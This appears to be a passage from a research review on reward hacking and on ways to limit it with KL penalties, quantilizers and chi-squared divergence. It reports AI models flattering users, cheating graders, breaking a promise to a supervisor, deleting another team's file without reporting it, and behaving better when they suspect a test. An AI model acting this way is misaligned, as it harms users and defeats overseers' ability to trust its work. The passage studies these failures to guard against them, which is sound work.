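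OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before release, had generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this error because they, like the new reward, measured whether users liked the model. An answer that won approval through flattery would have done well on both. The testers' unease was more independent evidence. OpenAI gave no figure for how much the flattery had increased, but the change was large enough that the company acted within days, after seeing how people were using the model.

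This case fits the argument better than the boat race does, because the designers ran checks that looked good and the new reward was informative about ordinary answers. Training then produced a model whose answers exploited the reward's errors.

### A reward model that overrated apologies

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a simpler error in a learned reward. A reward model trained on human preferences had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy then apologized persistently, which inflated its reward, and the training run collapsed.

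The error may have begun as a real pattern in the data. An assistant often apologizes when it turns down a harmful request or corrects a mistake, and labellers may well prefer that answer to the alternative. A reward model that learned to score apologies highly would then rank those answers as the labellers did. The error would show only when a policy apologized needlessly, which rarely happens in ordinary answers.

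The paper presents this as a single illustration, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common or serious such errors are. Separately, the researchers sorted answers to 100 prompts by hand into those that exploited the reward model and those that didn't, then compared the policy's internal activations for these answers. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. So a person could recognize the exploits by reading them, and the policy's activations also differed between exploits and normal answers.

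### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward throughout training. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and compared each count with the model's usual level before training. Citations had a weight of 1, jargon 0.7 and word count 0.3. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with no answer in the required form.

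During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The table shows the results for 320 separate test questions. Its last two rows are derived from the others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, as a share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
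| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| True reward if a missing answer counts as 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| True reward if a missing answer counts as −1 | 0.00 | −0.86 |

The flat true reward hides most of the damage. The model began only slightly better than guessing, so its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. After training it rarely answered, which also gives a total near zero. Someone who needed an answer to every question would have seen a much larger loss, as the last row shows. The gap between proxy and true reward therefore depends heavily on how the designer scores a failure to answer.

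This proxy was deliberately designed without a term for correctness, so it was wrong from the start. A bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1 even when it was right. The fault was also visible before training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the untrained model's responses that rated as more lawyerly, on a measure that depended mostly on length, were slightly less likely to be correct. Accuracy on that set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. Sahoo and Shenk compare this with the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, but those curves rise before they fall. The early checkpoints here show only a decline, as one would expect when a proxy doesn't track the goal even at first.

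Why the model stopped answering is less clear. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to their proxy, but the proof assumes that an answer at the end of a long response changes none of the three counts. Under that assumption, a long essay gets the same score with or without an answer. A limit on length probably led the model to leave answers out. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (pieces of words) and instructed the model to put its answer last, so a response that ran too long lost its answer. The proxy, meanwhile, rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than fit within the limit. Responses grew from 136 tokens to an average of 250 in the second half of training.

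The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have reached the length limit before giving one. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. They also trained only one model with one random seed, and its 65.7% accuracy comes from about 35 answers, which is too few to show that it kept its legal ability.

They noticed the failure because they had recorded correctness from the beginning. Other monitoring would have been less useful. Their score for detecting showy responses relied on much the same features as the proxy, and after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. An automatic citation check passed all 12 case names it extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, but for a bare case name it required only that each party's name have at least three letters.

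### Do language models learn to pursue reward?

Selection can explain all of these failures without assuming that the agent wants reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether language models learn to pursue reward anyway. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model in training or a script in a test.

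Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of a coding model that skips difficult tests out of habit. This model hacks its reward without having any beliefs about the grader, but a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

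This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
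2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents covered what the grader and the leadership prefer, but not how AI models behave, so that the trained model would have no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

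Each world needs two parties with opposite preferences. In early experiments that described only one party, models inferred that the others shared its preferences, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

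| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplies the late checkpoint's odds by 68. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if completing the task was what counted.

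A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly used the grader's preferred style when it conflicted with the wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. Their choices among the other three changed much less. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

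The results call for caution because they come mainly from coding tasks, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. The checkpoints were also not finished products. The study doesn't show that o3's actual reward was faulty. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty was to its advantage.

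Reward-seeking would nevertheless make a faulty reward more dangerous. A reward-seeking model keeps its beliefs about graders after training ends, so it could look for errors in a grader it has not encountered before. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked because it was striking, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contains a stray block of data that mentions a grader rewarding even numbers, and the model answers 4.

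*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes an episode in which the grader may have been wrong. In a training environment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that the published answer to a problem was incorrect but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned that training would penalize the honest answer relative to the one in the key. An error in the answer key is an ordinary case of a proxy that overrates a bad output, but here the model identified the likely error itself.

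### How often do current models cheat?

The rate of cheating varies widely among current models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

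*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested agents on scenarios covering 11 environments and ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent had freed the space, which is all that a simple reward for the task would measure.

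The table's figures come from Gray Swan and Faisal, except the two for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, which come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
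| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences at the top of the table probably mean little. In 250 runs, for example, a rate of 0.8% would be two cheats. The averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. That difference would matter a lot to someone whose work resembled the one bad scenario.

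Outsiders also can't tell from the rates which training rewards failed, because they don't know what rewards these models had. A model may cheat because training rewarded similar cheating, or because it learned an unintended goal from a correct reward. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, and the range among Google DeepMind's models suggests that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

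Other tests have found higher rates for OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, models have to find text hidden in a simulated system by following set rules. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Højmark and colleagues also cite the independent evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but OpenAI's newer models seem to cheat less openly than those from earlier in 2026.

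### Two readings of a low cheating rate

Apollo Research points out that visible misbehaviour may fall because models are becoming better aligned with what their developers want, or because they are getting better at working out what their graders reward. The difference could matter a great deal after release. Suppose one model cheats in 0.9% of all runs. Another recognizes 97% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 30% of runs it doesn't recognize as tests. Both cheat in 0.9% of tests, but in 1,000 unmonitored runs the first cheats about 9 times and the second about 300 times.

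The first explanation is plausible because developers can repair faulty graders, penalize the cheating they find, and train models to report problems honestly. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the right responses in advance. But a model could still recognize that an unfamiliar task looks like a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The experiment tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%.

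On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments but cheated often in two, averaging about 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 30%, although the two models have the same score in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited a flaw in a task from an outside benchmark. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it improved greatly only on a narrower kind of cheating.

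peralice calls these findings very tentative, and the result with the added line comes from a single task. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, which could influence an honest but careless agent too. The experiment therefore shows that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on what it reads about testing, but not that its low rate on other tests has the same cause.

Anthropic's own tests have a similar gap. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers' tools linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. A model that recognized a test might behave better than usual, or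 it might take a harmful action because it thought the consequences weren't real.

At least four kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Changed beliefs.** Researchers could repeat the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on the released models with the lowest cheating rates. If such a model stayed honest even when it believed that graders reward cheating, its honesty would not depend on anticipating them.
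- **Changed chances of detection.** Testers could offer the same shortcut in two versions of a task, one with obvious checks and one in which cheating seems impossible to detect. A model that cheats only in the second version is avoiding detection. The testers would need a hidden way to detect the cheating themselves.
- **Records of real work.** Developers could have people examine a random sample of completed tasks in detail and compare the rate of cheating with the rate in tests. This is expensive, because the most important cheats are those that look like good work.
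- **Changed internal activity.** Researchers could suppress a model's internal representation of graders or tests and see whether it cheats more. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

No single result is likely to be decisive. A model might disbelieve the documents in the first experiment, for example, or recognize the second as a test. But if a model behaved equally well in all four, the case for better training would be strong.

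A low rate of cheating among agents working alone may also fail to carry over to agents that can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of those shown an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those shown an empty record.

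An accepted cheat is evidence about what the grader rewards, so a reward-seeking agent would probably copy it. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as having failed review, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An agent that cared only about the grader's verdict would have had little reason to do this. Imitation probably explains part of the spread, and testing each agent alone would miss it.

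## Does keeping the agent close to its original behaviour prevent the failure?

If a proxy is accurate on the base policy's behaviour and wrong elsewhere, keeping the optimized policy close to the base policy limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. The limit depends heavily on how one measures closeness. KL divergence, the usual measure for language models, can be small even when the optimized policy occasionally behaves badly.

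### What a KL penalty allows

InstructGPT's training included a KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues tested how much such a penalty helps. They varied its weight while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At a given divergence from the base policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score levelled off sooner, so the effect was "akin to early stopping". Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm, so it is weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

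Stopping early helps only if bad outputs are still rare when training stops. The model of rare bad outputs, from Dandapanthula and colleagues, shows how little divergence that allows. If the base policy produces bad outputs with probability ε and the new policy produces them with probability p, the KL divergence can be as low as

p × log(p/ε) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.0375, this is 0.136 − 0.036, or 0.1 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats therefore allows just under 4% of outputs to be bad, 37 times as many as before, and a limit of 1 nat allows 22%. An optimizer would produce as many bad outputs as the limit allows, because they have the highest proxy reward.

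Making the bad outputs rarer in the base policy gives limited protection. If they start at one in a million, a KL limit of 0.1 nats still allows the trained policy to produce them 1.2% of the time, about 12,000 times as often. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Kwa and colleagues proved that when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, any KL budget above zero permits unlimited proxy reward.

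A KL limit does guarantee something if the true reward is bounded. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, to show that the average true reward can rise by at most

(range of the true reward) × √(KL/2)

The same inequality applies to the negative of the true reward, so the same limit applies to how far the average true reward can fall. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, it can fall by at most 22% of the range. At 2 nats the limit is 100% of the range, which guarantees nothing. Best-of-20 sampling already has a divergence of about 2 nats by the usual formula.

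### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter kind of closeness in a 2016 workshop paper, an idea summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1, a designer could draw 1,000 outputs from the base policy and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy rewards. If one output in a thousand is bad, the sample contains one on average, so the final choice is bad about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

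The guarantee has a short proof. A quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base policy's probability and scales it up by 1/q, so no output x becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy π. Let c(x) be the harm that x does, which is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ sum of (π(x)/q) × c(x) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the base policy)

The designer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful or why the proxy overrates them.

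MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among methods with this guarantee. All the harm might come from one output, so a method whose guarantee covers every possible kind of harm must apply the same cap to every output. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible under that cap by giving the outputs with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, until the total reaches 1.

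A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how safe its base policy is. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 runs. But if the base policy causes a disaster once in 50 runs, the guarantee doesn't rule out a disaster in every run.

MIRI's page also discusses an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result: such an agent might build a maximizer to get that result. A quantilizer would rarely do this if its base policy, such as a model of what people do, almost never does it.

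### When the quantilizer guarantee fails

The proof accounts only for harm, not for any good that the proxy leaves out. This matters if ordinary actions have large unmeasured effects in both directions. Suppose half of the base policy's actions each do 1,000 points of unmeasured good and the other half each do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm, so the effects average to zero. If the proxy scores the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions and loses 1,000 points on average. Its expected harm has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000, as the theorem allows, but it no longer does the good that offset the harm.

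Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition precise by writing the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown remainder and assuming that human demonstrations earn an average remainder of at least −k. If the remainder can never exceed c, a quantilizer's true reward is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q below its proxy reward. In the example, k is 0, c is 1,000 and q is 0.5, so this bound equals the loss of 1,000. If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or fully optimizing the proxy, not from a quantilizer. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

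Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, an agent played pinball, and the proxy was the game's score, which the agent could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained directly on the proxies exploited them in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers.

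The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the human demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, which should have suited them best because it was the only task in which the remainder had an upper limit. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap. A designer who can get good demonstrations should compare a quantilizer with simple imitation before relying on the quantilizer.

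Long tasks cause a different problem. If an agent makes 20 decisions and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of decisions can become about a million (2^20) times as likely. Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the factor at 2, but requires sampling and ranking them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for multi-step problems under the assumption that costs are independent, which would fail for an agent that wrote a harmful program one harmless-looking line at a time. The difficulty with long tasks supports the view in LessWrong's *Quantilization* that the quantilizer is more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

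### Chi-squared divergence

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties with KL divergence at one end and the quantilizer's cap at the other. Each penalty depends on the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, while the cap limits its largest value. The chi-squared divergence lies between them and is the average ratio under the new policy minus 1. Making a one-in-a-thousand output certain gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999.

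The table shows the largest share of bad outputs that each kind of limit allows.

| Limit on the new policy | Bad outputs start at 1 in 1,000 | Bad outputs start at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| No output more than 10 times as likely (q = 0.1) | 1% | 0.001% |

The chi-squared limit is stricter than the KL limit in general, since any policy that meets it has a KL divergence below 0.1 nats. The cap is not stricter than the KL limit in general, because it allows a KL divergence of up to 2.3 nats. Under the cap, a policy can change a great deal as long as it doesn't concentrate on rare outputs.

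*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses chi-squared divergence to train language models on a fixed set of human comparisons. The method changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average ratio in the chi-squared divergence also measures coverage, so a chi-squared penalty penalizes poor coverage. In the cleaning robot example from the first section, the average ratio is 5 for a policy that always sweeps and mops and 1,000 for one that always hides the mess under the rug.

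Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly, and that its result is never much worse than the base policy. The amount of data it needs grows with the average ratio of the policy it competes with. Methods that rely on a KL penalty can need data that cover every candidate policy, including the ones the proxy overrates. Huang and colleagues also show that a popular fix, adding a term that rewards DPO for imitating the base policy's answers, doesn't give the same guarantee in general.

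These results suggest that the failure comes partly from the algorithm, not only from missing data. But the guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single true reward behind them. Huang and colleagues prove that without such a reward, a guarantee of this kind is impossible.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* applies chi-squared divergence to agents that act over many steps. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The paper's definition of reward hacking, described in the first section, requires r to be positive. Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits,

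(gain in true reward)/σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

If both rewards are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so any further gain in proxy reward has to come from the true reward.

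The cleaning robot's score-matching proxy has a correlation of 0.987 with the true reward. For a policy that always sweeps and mops, χ² is 4. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 2.19 points, and the actual gain is 2.81. For a policy that always hides the mess, χ² is 999. The theorem allows a loss of up to 4.22 points, and the actual loss is 4.19.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ(proxy) × √((1 − r²) × χ²). The next table compares this method with the others.

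| How the robot is optimized | Evenings with the mess under the rug | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1% | 2.19 |
| Proxy reward with no penalty | 100% | −2.00 |
| KL penalty of the best possible strength | 4.7% | 4.09 |
| Chi-squared penalty from the theorem | 2.5% | 4.83 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 4.93 |

All three methods of keeping the robot close to its original behaviour prevent the collapse in this example. But the chi-squared penalty requires knowing the correlation r, and the designer who reviewed 200 evenings without seeing the robot hide mess under the rug would have measured r as exactly 1. The formula would then set the penalty to zero, and the robot would hide the mess every evening. The quantilizer doesn't need r, but it does well partly because the best behaviour, sweeping and mopping, was already common.

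### Limiting the states an agent reaches

For language models, the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities that the optimized policy and the base policy give each answer. *Correlated Proxies* argues that a penalty on actions isn't enough when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes, the proxy includes the cost of insulin, so an optimized policy gives slightly less insulin each time. Its individual doses look much like the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

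The paper therefore penalizes differences in how often the policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action. It proves that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can support a lower bound like the one above. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

The researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and used it to estimate how often the policies visit each state. They tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, on a language model, and on a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The gridworld's proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and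 higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
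| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. The penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalizing states as well as actions greatly improved the glucose result. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker, because a KL penalty on states and actions did nearly as well in the glucose task, and a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result in the pandemic task.

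These results are also more favourable than a designer should expect, because for each method the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. Even with the best penalty strength, the pandemic policy closed only a small part of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

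Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but ask for the best policy under the worst possible true reward. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. If g is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the smallest possible gain in true reward is

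r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

again in standard deviations. For the robot that always hides the mess, this comes to a loss of 4.19 points, which is exactly what happens.

They trained policies to maximize worst-case return in the same five environments. These policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method, as expected given their training objective, and were competitive in true reward. A fairer test used 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of these correlations.

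Neither theorem covers states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation does not restrict the reward there. Liu and colleagues also found that some policies from the earlier method visited such states anyway, because the network that compared the two policies had too little training to detect these visits. Training it longer reduced them substantially. The researchers report the visits separately and exclude the affected trajectories from their worst-case scores, so those scores omit what may be the most dangerous behaviour.

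The researchers know of no principled way to choose r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it also doesn't show that the true reward has the chosen correlation with the proxy.

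### The price of staying close

These limits restrict good behaviour as much as bad. Suppose a base policy finds an excellent solution once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most once in 100,000. Making the solution routine would require a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a millionfold increase in harm. A KL limit also restricts improvement because, by Pinsker's inequality, raising the true reward by half its range requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

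Staying close to the base policy therefore works best when that policy already does the right thing fairly often and the designer wants it done more reliably. It helps much less when the designer wants the agent to discover things the base policy almost never would. A proxy that distinguished the excellent solution from the rare bad outputs would help, but none of these methods provides one.

The right distance also depends on the error the designer is worried about. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Reviewing outputs can help with the estimate. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in a random sample of 3,000 from the base policy, the policy's harmful share is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a quantilizer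 with q = 0.1 then keeps its own harmful share below 1%. But this works only if the reviewers can recognize harm, and 1% may still be far too high if a single failure would be a disaster.

Some tasks have no good base policy to stay close to, and a guarantee of doing no worse than a bad policy is of little use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that KL penalties rely on a reference policy that already performs well, and they designed their method of repairing rewards for cases where no such policy is available.

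A base policy that is safe in one environment can also be unsafe in another. In Lavaland, for example, a robot that wanders at random is harmless on the training map but can enter lava on the test map. If it does so on 5% of runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this base policy could enter lava on up to 50%. Similarly, a value of the correlation r measured on the training map may not hold on the test map.

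The guarantees also weaken if the designer repeatedly replaces the base policy. Suppose a designer quantilizes with q = 0.1, trains a new base policy to imitate the result, and does this three times. Each round can make an output up to 10 times as likely, so after three rounds it can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. An output that started with a probability of one in a thousand could become the only one the policy produces.

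## Can the errors in a reward function be found or allowed for in advance?

Keeping the trained policy close to the base policy limits the harm from a faulty proxy but does not correct the proxy. Designers can also look for faults before optimizing, collect labels where faults are most likely, or make the agent act as if its reward might be wrong.

### What held-out accuracy predicts

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with people on comparisons held out of training. This test can miss a fatal error. The cleaning robot's score-matching proxy ranks hiding the mess first when it should come last. But if the designer compared random pairs of the robot's ordinary evenings, the proxy would correctly order 99.7% of the pairs that differ, because so few involve the rug. Liu, Shi and Sun make the same point about language models, arguing that a reward model must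 also be reliable on the outputs that optimization will produce.

Benchmark scores predict results well when optimization is weak. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the results of its choices was 0.87. However, if the base policy gives an overrated answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 would return it only 1.6% of the time, so errors on such rare answers would hardly affect this correlation.

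The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning, which Malik and colleagues tried with 17 reward models. Reward models with low scores tended to produce poor policies, but those that scored from 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all, apparently because they were built on a different language model from the policy.

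Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relationship. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

One reason is that accuracy counts every misranking equally. If a bad answer already scores below the policy's average, training will generally make it rarer, so its exact score matters little. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1 point, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially gave the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these true rewards made the policy stall on the mediocre answer, while a proxy that wrongly scored that answer at −1 led it directly to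 the best one. Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better, but its correlation with the gain was still below 0.4.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

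Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed length of training, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect. The probability below which errors are negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The theorem is therefore consistent with the model of rare bad outputs and with the earlier result that stronger optimization makes rarer errors matter.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

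Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied a failure that two common checks miss: whether the reward model separates successes from failures, and whether the policy succeeds more often as training continues. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that takes eight images of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. The researchers trained the robot in simulation and used the simulator's record of each drawer's position, which Robometer was not given, to determine what had happened.

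Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it opened the upper drawer instead. The table shows the change in these rates, in percentage points, under different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
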